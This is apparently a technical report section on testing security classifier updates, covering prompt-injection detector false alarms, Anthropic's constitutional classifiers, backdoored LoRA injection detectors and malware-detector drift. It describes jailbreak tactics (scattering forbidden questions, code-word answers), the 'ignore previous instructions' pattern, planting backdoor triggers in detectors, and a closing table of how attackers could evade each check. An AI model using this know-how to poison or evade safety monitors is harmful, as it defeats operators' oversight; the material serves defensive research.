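Average robustness can also hide large differences between classes. Benz and colleagues found in 2021 that accuracy under attack could vary by more than 30 points from one class to another, according to *GF-Score* (2026). *Enhancing Robust Fairness via Confusional Spectral Regularization* (2025) cites a finding by Xu and colleagues from the same year that adversarial training can create severe disparities between classes while it raises average robustness. Later work found that training against larger changes to the inputs widened these differences.

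This happens because moving a boundary away from one class moves it toward the other. If training moves the boundary between cats and dogs away from the cats, an attacker needs a larger change to disguise a cat, but some dogs are then classified as cats. In a malware detector, the false positives are the legitimate programs most similar to malware, and these may all be of one kind, such as remote-access tools.

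Several methods try to even out the losses across classes by giving weak classes more weight, using different attack strengths for different classes, or training for the worst class instead of the average. *Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness* (2025) adjusts the class weights during training and reports fairer results. It does not explain why class accuracies under attack tend to form two clusters, one high and one low. These methods, like macro-averages, help only groups that someone has labelled.

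### Mixed results in malware detectors

Early malware experiments had mixed results. In *Adversarial Perturbations Against Deep Neural Networks for Malware Classification* (2016), retraining some networks on altered malware helped at first, but adding more of it raised the attack's success rate to as much as 79%. For networks whose training data were half malware, the best result was a drop in that rate from 69% to 68%. In *Adversarial Deep Learning for Robust Detection of Binary Encoded Malware* (2018), adversarially trained models tended to have a higher false positive rate and a lower false negative rate, as expected, but one training method had the opposite effect.

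In *Malware Evasion Attack and Defense* (2019), by contrast, both kinds of error fell. Adversarial training raised recall on altered malware from 30.4% to 93.1%, and the FPR fell from 3.6% to 0.2% according to the text, or 0.5% in the results table. The retrained model was also trained on additional clean files and ordinary malware, which could explain much of the drop in FPR. Another defence, defensive distillation, also caught more altered malware but flagged 57% of clean files.

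*How to Train your Antivirus* (2024) reports a slight rise in clean accuracy after adversarial training. It offers two explanations. The retrained model had 15 more rounds of training, and the altered samples may have kept it from overfitting. In the same paper, training on changes calculated from the model's gradients, a common shortcut, gave little protection against attackers who altered working programs. An operator can therefore train against one attack and remain exposed to the one that people use. In the 2026 study of mislabelled adversarial malware, retraining with correct labels also generally helped.

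### Filters that react to the word "ignore"

Prompt-injection detectors have a well-documented false-alarm problem. Many injections tell a language model to ignore its previous instructions, so a detector can score well in training by treating "ignore" as a sign of attack. It then flags a programmer who asks whether to ignore a code warning. Li and Liu (2024) call this over-defence in *InjecGuard*.

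To measure it, they built a benchmark named NotInject. They looked for words that were much more common in attacks than in harmless prompts, and filtered the list with a language model and three human reviewers. GPT-4o-mini then wrote 339 harmless prompts, 113 each with one, two or three of these trigger words. Unlike the triggers in earlier sections, these words don't activate a planted backdoor. Since every prompt is harmless, a detector's error rate on NotInject is its FPR on harmless prompts that contain trigger words.

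| Detector | Recall on injections | FPR, other harmless prompts | FPR, NotInject |
|---|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard | 97.1% | 73.2% | 99.1% |
| Fmops | 93.5% | 65.4% | 94.4% |
| GPT-4o | 79.1% | 9.2% | 13.3% |
| InjecGuard | 77.4% | 14.3% | 12.7% |
| LakeraGuard | 53.2% | 9.1% | 12.4% |
| ProtectAIv2 | 48.6% | 13.8% | 43.4% |
| LlamaGuard3 | 28.3% | 4.8% | 0.3% |

The two detectors with the highest recall also raise by far the most false alarms, while LlamaGuard3 has an excellent FPR but misses most attacks. These three could almost be one detector at different thresholds. But GPT-4o's recall was 26 percentage points higher than LakeraGuard's at nearly the same FPR. GPT-4o took almost eight seconds per prompt, compared with about 15 milliseconds for InjecGuard, which Li and Liu trained themselves. A better combination of recall and FPR may therefore require more computing time.

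### A better curve or a different threshold?

If recall and the FPR both rise after an update, the new model may just be flagging more of everything, as Shire and Kim's probe did on Mistral-7B. Comparing the old and new models' recall at the same FPR shows whether the update did more than that. If the new model's recall is higher, its ROC curve is better at that point, but if recall is equal, the update has only moved the system along the old curve.

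Published results often give just one recall and one FPR per model, so this comparison requires an assumption. If scores follow two bell curves with equal spread, the distance between their means, in standard deviations, is

separation = z(recall) − z(FPR)

where z(q) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share q of the area below it. Changing the threshold changes both terms equally and leaves the separation alone. The bell-curve classifier in the second section has a separation of 4 at every threshold.

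Li and Liu's experiments with their own training data show why this is useful. They added 435 injections in formats that were rare in the original data, such as email and CSV files. They also tried adding 1,000 harmless prompts built around words that the detector wrongly flagged as attacks. They found these words by running the trained detector on each entry in its vocabulary separately. The separations below are calculated from their results.

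| Added to the training data | Recall | FPR, other harmless | FPR, NotInject | Separation, other harmless | Separation, NotInject |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 70.2% | 21.5% | 24.8% | 1.32 | 1.21 |
| Attacks | 76.0% | 18.6% | 35.7% | 1.60 | 1.07 |
| Harmless prompts | 71.6% | 15.3% | 10.6% | 1.60 | 1.82 |
| Both | 77.4% | 14.3% | 12.7% | 1.82 | 1.89 |

The attack samples made up less than 1% of the training set, and their labels were correct. Recall and ordinary false alarms both improved, but the FPR on prompts with trigger words rose by 11 points, which an operator who tested only the first two would have missed. The lower separation suggests that resetting the threshold wouldn't fully repair this. At the old NotInject FPR, recall would be about 65%, down from 70%. Training on the harmless prompts too made every measure in the table better than the original detector's.

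Li and Liu also tried a standard method for making models rely less on single words. It cut the FPR on NotInject from 35.7% to 13.3%, but recall fell by 10.4 points to 65.5%. The method did more than trade recall for fewer false positives, because separation on NotInject rose from 1.07 to 1.51. Raising the threshold to reach the same FPR would have left recall at about 48%.

The gains from harmless training data are probably somewhat inflated on NotInject, because GPT-4o-mini wrote both the training and test prompts from the same instructions. The drop in false positives on other harmless prompts is better evidence, because those came from separate benchmarks. The gains also depended on the retraining method. When the team fine-tuned the existing detector on the harmless prompts instead of training from scratch, the FPR on NotInject fell only from 35.7% to 31.9%.

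Newer filters do much better on NotInject, though some still react to trigger words. In *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), Granite's FPR rose from 1.8% on prompts with one trigger word to 10.6% on those with three. Qwen3Guard's rose from 0% to 3.5% over the same range, and LLaDA-Guard flagged none of the 339 prompts. LlamaGuard3's results show that a low FPR on this benchmark means little without recall on real injections. NotInject's prompts are also isolated, so *CAPTURE* (2025) places its trigger words in the context of particular applications, such as questions about films or shares.

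Lapine wrote in a March 2026 release note for the security company CrowdStrike that an update had reduced false positives on harmless prompts with words such as "ignore" and improved detection of disguised attacks. The note gives no error rates, so customers can't tell how large either improvement was.

### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic has published unusually detailed figures for a filter trained on simulated attacks. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) wrote lists of permitted and forbidden topics, called a constitution. Language models generated harmless and harmful training examples from these lists, and other programs disguised the examples with translations, paraphrases and known jailbreaks. One classifier checks the user's prompt, and another checks the answer as the model generates it.

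| 2025 version | Forbidden topic | Attack success with and without the classifiers | Refusals of real Claude.ai traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 0.5%, against 14% | About 44% |
| Improved | The same | Below the prototype's | About 1.74% |
| Improved, narrower | Chemical weapons | Under 5%, against 86% | 0.38 points more than without classifiers |

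The refusal figures come from production traffic and the attack figures from tests. The narrower version's attack figure of 86% isn't comparable with the prototype's 14%, because the narrower version was tested on synthetic attacks selected to work on an unprotected model, and the prototype on a random sample of what paid testers had typed. The narrower version added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

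Between the first two versions, refusals fell by a factor of 25 while attack success also fell. Moving the threshold along a single ROC curve could not have done both. However, the testers had designed their attacks against the prototype, so the improved version might have done worse against attacks designed to break it. The often-quoted 0.38 is for a filter with a narrower task, which makes the drop from 44% look larger than it was for the original task.

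Sharma and colleagues also found that their classifiers refused too many harmless prompts when trained on every successful attack from an automated attack generator. They therefore kept only the attacks that had extracted a relevant answer and added about as many harmless questions on the same dangerous topics, such as whether international law bans chemical weapons. For the chemical-weapons version, they left this material out because some of the "harmless" questions were too close to the forbidden ones.

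Harmless training data also helped the classifier catch attacks. Removing the examples generated from the list of permitted topics greatly reduced the share of attacks caught, even though the training set still contained a general pool of harmless text. The team chose thresholds that kept false positives under fixed limits. A classifier that better separates harmful from harmless text can use a lower threshold within those limits, so it catches more attacks. Larger classifiers and more training data also generally raised recall at a fixed false positive rate. However, data collected from outside can be poisoned, as the poisoning of rapid response showed.

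In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) changed the design because attackers had learned to scatter a forbidden question through a long prompt, or to have the model answer in code words that looked innocent on their own. The new "exchange" classifier reads the answer together with the prompt. To save computing time, the team then put a lightweight classifier in front of a more compute-intensive one. In the final version, the lightweight classifier is a probe that reads the language model's activations.

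| System | Serious vulnerabilities found | Test queries | Refusals, production traffic | Relative computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two stages | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Two stages with probe | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

A serious vulnerability is an attack that got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. The first-stage probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, and the system refuses 0.05% of traffic, or roughly one in 110 of the exchanges the probe passes on. The first stage can therefore raise many false alarms without bothering users, but the second stage cannot check anything the first fails to pass on. Some of the savings also came from newer models and more efficient software.

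Cunningham and colleagues compare their 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025. Their table shows a smaller improvement, from 0.073% to 0.050%, because it uses their implementation of the older design for the same broad set of weapons as the baseline. The final version also refuses more traffic than the two designs before it.

The evidence for greater robustness is weaker than the table suggests. If the final version were as vulnerable as the previous generation, it would still have at most one of their 14 combined vulnerabilities about 15% of the time by chance. The testers' questions, rewards and instructions also changed over the course of testing. Expert testers outside the bounty programme did find universal jailbreaks (ones that work on most forbidden questions) for the two-stage system. A separate test on about 7,000 recorded attack exchanges provides stronger evidence of a better curve. With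 every classifier set to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, combining the probe with an external classifier let fewer attacks through than either did alone, apparently because they made different mistakes. The team chose the weights for each combination using the test data, which favours the combinations slightly, but equal weights did almost as well.

The production figures include all refusals, justified or not, so they don't measure precision. If one exchange in 10,000 were harmful, a system that refused 0.05% of traffic would have at most 20% precision.

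These figures are also averages over mostly ordinary conversations, and false positives are more common in chemistry. The 2025 chemical-weapons filter wrongly flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU but 26% of the harder ones in GPQA. Among real WildChat conversations about chemistry, it blocked 3.4% that the language model would have answered, nine times the increase in refusals on general traffic. Larger classifiers made fewer of these mistakes at equal robustness, which suggests that the smaller ones had not learned enough to distinguish advanced chemistry from weapons work. The probe in the 2026 system had the same weakness, flagging more harmless science requests than the external classifiers did at the same refusal rate on WildChat.

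## How can an operator tell which decisions an update has made worse?

The most direct way for an operator to tell is to run the old and new versions of the classifier on the same items and examine the decisions that changed. A release test based on this comparison has six steps.

1. Freeze a trusted test set. People the operator trusts collect and label it, nobody trains on it, and no outsider can add to it.
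2. Set both versions' thresholds to give the same FPR on the legitimate items, then compare recall. Repeat the comparison at the threshold that customers will get.
3. Calculate recall for each kind of malicious item and the FPR for each kind of legitimate item, with an interval around each figure.
4. Run both versions on the same live traffic, while only the old version blocks anything.
5. Inspect every item that the two versions treat differently.
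6. Keep the old version, its threshold and its training data, so that the operator can go back.

### A test set that outsiders cannot feed

Operators often test a classifier on a random part of the data they have just collected for training. If an attacker has inserted mislabelled items into that data, some of them end up in the test set, and the test counts the poisoned classifier as correct when it repeats their wrong labels. A test set fixed before the attack avoids this.

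The legitimate items in the test set must be labelled extremely accurately. In *A Framework for Rapidly Developing and Deploying Protection*, Swanda, Chang and colleagues (2025) describe how Cisco updates its filters against attacks on language models. They consider a labelling error rate above the desired false positive rate (FPR) unworkable. Suppose a classifier has a recall of 95% and an FPR of 0.1%, but 0.5% of the test items labelled harmless are really attacks. The classifier flags most of these attacks, and each one it flags is counted as a false positive. Its measured FPR is therefore about 0.57%, and about five out of six apparent false positives are correct decisions.

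*Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!* (2021) suggests that a test set for model updates can include critical cases, much as software developers rerun old tests on every new version. For an antivirus product, these might be installers for common printers and games, files that once caused a false alarm, and samples from every malware family still in circulation. Old malware is included because attackers reuse it. *Regression-aware Continual Learning for Android Malware Detection* (2025) uses the term "security regression" for cases where an updated detector misses malware it used to catch.

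Many subgroups in such a set will be small, so their results need confidence intervals. If the new version catches 19 of 20 files from a family, its recall on that family is 95%, but the 95% confidence interval (by Wilson's method, which suits small samples) runs from 76% to 99%. If it catches 190 of 200, the interval runs from 91% to 97%.

### An unchanged alert count with 600 changed decisions

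The million-item classifier from the first section flags 1,949 items, 950 of them malicious. Suppose an updated version also flags 1,949 items in the same traffic.

| | New version flags it | New version lets it through |
|---|---|---|
| Old version flags it | 1,649 | 300 |
| Old version lets it through | 300 | 997,751 |

The updated version flags 300 new items and stops flagging 300 others, so the alert count is the same. Analysts examine all 600 and find 40 malicious items in each group. The update has therefore gained 40 true positives and lost 40 others, and it has replaced 260 old false alarms with 260 new ones. Recall, FPR, precision, accuracy and F1 are all unchanged. But the 40 lost items are all the samples of one malware family, which the classifier no longer catches.

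The analysts could discover this by labeling only the 600 items on which the two versions disagreed, but they would miss the ten malicious items that both versions let through.

A decision that goes from right to wrong is a negative flip. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) divides the number of negative flips by all items, which gives 300 in a million here, or 0.03%. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) divides by the items that the old version got right, which makes almost no difference when nearly all traffic is harmless and correctly classified. Counting only malicious items is more informative, because it shows that the update misses 40 of the 950 that the old version caught, or 4.2%. The 2026 paper found no signal that predicts negative flips in every setting, so operators still have to run both versions.

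McNemar's test, which dates from 1947, checks whether one version is right more often than the other or whether the difference could be chance. Let b be the number of items that only the old version classified correctly and c the number that only the new version did. If the versions are equally good, each of these items is as likely to fall into one group as the other, like a series of coin tosses. For large numbers of changed items, one calculates

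χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c)

A value above 3.84 would occur by chance less than 5% of the time. For small numbers, calculating the coin-toss probability exactly is better.

*Model Evaluation, Model Selection, and Algorithm Selection in Machine Learning* (2018) gives two examples in which one model is 99.7% accurate and the other 99.6% on 10,000 test items. In the first, the more accurate model is right on 11 items that the other gets wrong, and the reverse is true of 1 item. The p-value is 0.004, or 0.006 by the exact method. In the second, those counts are 25 and 15, and the p-value is 0.11. Although the difference in accuracy is the same, only the first example gives convincing evidence that one model is better.

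In the example with 600 changed decisions, 300 were for the worse and 300 for the better, so χ² is zero, which is correct because both versions are right equally often. For the lost malware family alone, all 40 changed decisions were for the worse, and the p-value is about two in a trillion. The operator can therefore miss a failure completely unless they also apply the test to subgroups.

A paired test of the two versions requires running both on the same items and knowing the correct labels for the items that changed. The items must also be independent of one another, and similar files from one family are not. Even if every change is in the same direction, a family needs at least six changed files to be flagged at the 5% level. An operator who tests 100 families at that level would get about five false warnings if the update had no real effect on any family. The usual remedy is the Bonferroni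 correction, which divides the 5% by 100 and raises the minimum to twelve changes in the same direction. An update that newly misses eight of a family's 20 files would then not be flagged, although an analyst would want to look at those files.

Negative flips are also normal. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) points out that a new model can make fewer errors overall and still fail on items that the old one got right. To find out how many changes to expect, an operator can train two models on the same trusted data with different random starting values and count the items on which they disagree.

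### Shadow testing and release gates

According to Swanda and colleagues, Cisco's engineers install each new version of a filter beside the one customers are using, and neither version changes after installation. A new model takes several days to weeks to complete the following process.

Cisco's engineers put the new version in a test environment next to the current one and run it on a curated set of prompts. Threat analysts and the model's owners review the differences between the versions and correct systematic errors, such as repeated false alarms, with hand-written signatures. The new version then runs in production in shadow mode, scoring prompts without blocking any. Cisco releases it only if the changes in recall, in the false positive rate at the threshold in use and in the share of prompts flagged stay within set limits. Customers move to the new version gradually, and Cisco can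 move them back.

Signatures go through a faster process because their effects are easier to predict. The team scans all its stored prompts with the old and new signatures and inspects the differences in the results before release.

The procedure is sensible, but the paper doesn't show how well it works, because it gives no numerical limits for the gates and no error rates from before and after a release. The gate that checks the share of prompts flagged would have passed the update with 600 changed decisions, while the review of differences could have caught it. Cisco's data also come partly from public datasets and customer traffic, to which attackers can contribute. When Cisco can't use customers' actual prompts, it checks the flag rate on synthetic or previously captured ones, which may not include the customers' unusual but legitimate requests.

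Shadow testing covers only what arrives during the trial, so an attacker with a backdoor can wait until the new version is in use before sending the trigger. Going back to the old version stops the attack, but the poisoned items are still in the training data and would affect the next update. The operator therefore needs the old training data as well as the old model.

### Probing for hidden triggers

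Another way to look for a backdoor is to try many possible triggers before release. Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, tested this on LoRA adapters, small files of additional weights that adapt a language model to a task. People share hundreds of thousands of these adapters on public sites. Lelle's adapters turned a small model, Qwen 2.5 1.5B, into a prompt injection detector.

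The simulated attacker controlled the training and added mislabelled injections that carried a trigger, a short reference to an internet standard. With 25 poisoned examples, about 4% of the training set, the detector missed every injection that began with the trigger. Its accuracy on the clean test set was 95.7% and its recall was 91.7%, both the same as without poisoning.

To find such backdoors, Lelle put each of 21 prefixes in front of known injections and measured how often the detector let them through. The prefixes included the trigger, five other references to standards in the same series, citations of other technical documents, rare phrases and claims of authority.

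| Poisoned examples | Miss rate with the most effective prefix | Mean miss rate over 21 prefixes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 0% |
| 5 | 2% | 0% |
| 15 | 28% | 7% |
| 20 | 53% | 9% |
| 25 | 100% | 30% |
| 50 | 100% | 32% |

A narrow backdoor is much easier to see in the highest miss rate for any one prefix than in the mean across prefixes. With 20 poisoned examples, the classifier missed more than half of the injections that used one prefix, but the mean miss rate was 9%. A single effective prefix out of 21 can raise the mean by at most 4.8 percentage points, and a longer list of prefixes would lower that limit.

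The mean can still reveal such a backdoor if the operator knows what is normal for clean adapters. Lelle tested 30 poisoned and four clean adapters and set the alarm thresholds just above the clean adapters' results. Both the mean miss rate and the gap between the highest and mean miss rates then identified all 30 poisoned adapters. There were no false alarms, but setting the thresholds this way guaranteed that. Four clean adapters are also too few to estimate the FPR, since a test with a true FPR of 50% would flag none of them about one time in 16.

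The results depended on having a prefix close to the trigger. Without the six references to the same series of standards, probing identified only 25 or 26 of the 30 poisoned adapters. The ones it missed had 15 to 19 poisoned examples, and adapters with that many let through, on average, about a third to a half of injections with the trigger. Citations of other bodies' standards were poor substitutes, even when they had the same layout. The most heavily poisoned adapter let through 17% of injections with these citations, compared with 96% with new references to the original series.

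Which prefixes work also depends on the underlying model. When Lelle trained Llama 3.2 1B on the same poisoned data, the model learned to react to the trigger's first word instead of the name of the series. A nonsense phrase that started with the same letters worked almost as well as the trigger.

Lelle also tried a longer trigger made mostly of ordinary words. With this trigger, between 67% and 90% of injections got through, but when the list contained nothing similar, the gap for most of the poisoned adapters was no larger than for a clean one. The mean clearly exceeded its alarm threshold for two of the three poisoned adapters.

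A list of prefixes may also miss triggers at the end of a prompt, in its formatting, or in surrounding information such as the date. Lelle added the prefixes only to injections, so the test can't find triggers that make a detector block harmless prompts. An operator could look for those by adding the same prefixes to harmless prompts.

An operator can check the adapter's weights without guessing the trigger. One statistic, how much the size of the weights varies between parts of the adapter, separated all 30 poisoned adapters from the clean ones. The statistic's ROC area fell from 1.000 to 0.65 on a larger model from the same family. The alarm threshold also failed for adapters of a different size, missing every poisoned adapter among the smaller ones and flagging every clean adapter among the larger ones.

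### Monitoring after release

After release, users complain about false alarms but rarely notice misses, so operators hear about misses much less often. Random checks don't make up for this, because inspectors would have to examine about 20,000 of the items that the million-item classifier lets through to find one miss. If an update nearly doubled the number of misses, they would still have to examine about 10,000.

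Swanda and colleagues also have people review near-misses, which are items the classifier almost flagged. This finds ordinary misses more efficiently, but poisoning can push the targeted items' scores far below the threshold, where reviewers rarely look. Operators can also regularly replay known attacks through the live system, although this covers only attacks they already have.

Reliable labels can take a long time to arrive. *TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2018), a study of Android malware detectors, cites earlier research which found that antivirus verdicts become stable after about a year. A company that updates its detector every month would have released about twelve newer versions by then. It can use early verdicts in the meantime, but some of them will change.

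The lack of complaints about misses can also bias the updates. If the operator adds every confirmed false alarm to the training data but learns of few misses, updates may reduce false alarms while recall falls unnoticed. Attackers can also submit false complaints, as spammers did when they reported their own messages to Gmail as "not spam".

*SpecGuard* (Wen, Salem and colleagues, 2026) tries to detect a backdoor in a language model while the model is in use. Many services speed up their models with speculative decoding, in which a small draft model proposes the next few words or word fragments and the main model accepts or rejects them. When a trigger changes the main model's answer, a clean draft model keeps proposing the normal one, so the main model usually rejects more proposals. The service already makes these decisions, so recording them takes almost no extra work.

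Wen and colleagues prove a minimum for the expected fall in the acceptance rate:

fall ≥ attack success rate × d − 2m

Here d is how much a successful attack changes the main model's next-word probabilities, and m is the normal mismatch between the two models, both on a scale from 0 to 1. If d is 0.8 and m is 0.2, an attack that always works lowers the acceptance rate by at least 0.4. If it works half the time, no fall is guaranteed. An attacker can therefore make the attack harder to detect by making it less reliable. The method works best if the draft model is clean, and it has very little to measure when a classifier outputs a single word.

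### Drift or poisoning?

Malware and legitimate software change over time, and this drift can produce the same symptoms as a targeted attack. In *Detecting Concept Drift in Evolving Malware Families Using Rule-Based Classifier Representations* (2026), periodically retrained classifiers were about 98% accurate on four malware families, but accuracy on a fifth fell to 60% in the middle of the year. The paper treats this as drift, yet none of the drift measures it tested reliably predicted such losses across families.

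Testing both versions on old and recent items helps to narrow down the cause.

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen items | Baseline | Lower recall comes from the update |
| Recent items | Lower recall comes from changes in the items | Lower recall may come from either |

Retraining on recent malware can make a detector forget older families, so worse results on frozen items don't prove poisoning. The operator can retrain without the data from a suspicious source or week and see whether the results recover, much as Nelson and colleagues tested whether single messages worsened results on a validation set. Poisoning that hides a new malware family is the hardest to recognise. The frozen set has no examples of the family, so the operator sees only low recall on recent items, which ordinary drift can also cause.

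To distinguish items that contain a backdoor trigger from those that are merely new, Yudin and colleagues add random noise to an item's features and measure how much the classifier's output changes. If the classifier has already learned the backdoor, noise can damage the trigger and reverse the decision, so the output should change more for items with the trigger. Their early results on network and Android malware detectors were promising, but too little noise leaves the trigger intact and too much disrupts the output for every item. Because the method works only after the classifier has learned the backdoor, it can't keep the first poisoned items out of the training data.

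### Testing in order of time

A random split of several years' data lets a classifier train on malware from after the period it is tested on. It may then recognise a "new" family because it has already seen later members of it. Pendlebury and colleagues propose three rules to prevent such misleading results:

- Every training item must be older than every test item.
- Malicious and legitimate items in each test period must come from the same dates, or the classifier may learn to distinguish old apps from new ones.
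- The test set must have a realistic share of malware, which they put at about 10% for Android apps.

They tested two published detectors on 129,728 apps from 2014 to 2016. The table shows F1 with 10% malware in both training and testing.

| Test | DREBIN | MaMaDroid |
|---|---|---|
| Random splits across all three years | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Training on 2014, testing on 2015 and 2016 | 0.58 | 0.32 |

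A high share of malware in the test set could hide this decline. When MaMaDroid was trained on 90% malware, its F1 in the time-ordered test was 0.30 with 10% malware in the test set and 0.96 with 90%.

To compare detectors over time, Pendlebury and colleagues calculate a measure such as F1 for each month and take the area under the resulting curve:

area under time = 1 / (N − 1) × the sum of (fₖ + fₖ₊₁) / 2 for k from 1 to N − 1

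Over two years, the normalized area under the monthly F1 curve was 0.58 for DREBIN and 0.64 for a neural network using the same features, although DREBIN did better in the first few months. Like other averages, this one can hide a short failure. If F1 were zero in one month and 0.9 in all the others, the area over 24 months would fall by only about 0.04.

Retraining doesn't remove the need for such tests. The extended version, *TESSERACT* (2024), found that even retrained classifiers may perform inconsistently over time. Detectors can also get worse without an attack. *AsmRAG* (2026) reports that the F1 of a detector based on EMBER features fell from 0.948 on files from mid-2023 to 0.905 on files from the second half of 2024.

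The three rules are not sufficient either. In *Beyond the TESSERACT*, Chow, D'Onghia and colleagues (2025) compared two datasets that follow the rules and cover the same years. Five detectors all had a higher F1 on the same dataset, possibly because it counted an app as malware only if at least 15 antivirus engines flagged it, while the other required only four. A single split date can also produce a good result by chance, so repeating the test with several dates is safer.

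Dates can be wrong too. According to Chow and colleagues, attackers can easily change the creation date stored in an Android app, which could put a file on the wrong side of the split. The dates when apps first reached VirusTotal matched Google Play's upload dates only slightly better than random dates did. For tests meant to represent an app store, they recommend using the store's own upload dates.

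A detector that adapts well to drift can still be easy to attack. *REPLICANT* (2026) tested Android malware detectors over three years. Updating them with newly labelled apps raised their F1 score over time from 26.7 to 49.8 out of 100, but attackers with full knowledge of the detectors still succeeded 98.2% of the time. Adversarial training reduced the attackers' success to nearly zero but raised the F1 score only to 29.5. Operators therefore need to test for drift and for attacks separately.

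### What each check costs and how attackers could avoid it

| Check | Main cost | Poisoning it can catch | How an informed attacker could respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen test set, by subgroup | Careful labelling and regular additions | Attacks on families or software in the set | Target something too new or rare to be in it |
| Both versions on live traffic | Double the computing, plus labels for changed decisions | Attacks that affect current traffic | Wait until after release to send the targeted items |
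| Probing with prefixes | About 1,300 classifications for 21 prefixes and 60 injections | Backdoors with a trigger similar to a listed prefix | Choose a different kind of trigger |
| Acceptance rate in speculative decoding | Almost nothing if the service already uses it | Backdoors in use | Make the attack less reliable, or poison the draft model |
| Retraining without a suspicious batch | One training run per batch | Poison from one source or period | Spread the poison across sources and months |
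| Time-ordered test | Reliable dates and several splits | Little on its own, but it shows normal decline | Forge the dates stored in files |

For most operators, the frozen test set and the comparison on live traffic are worth setting up first, because they also catch accidental failures. Probing takes little effort, so operators can add it whenever a model or adapter comes from someone else. Operators can make several of these checks harder to evade by keeping some test items and prefixes secret and replacing them regularly.
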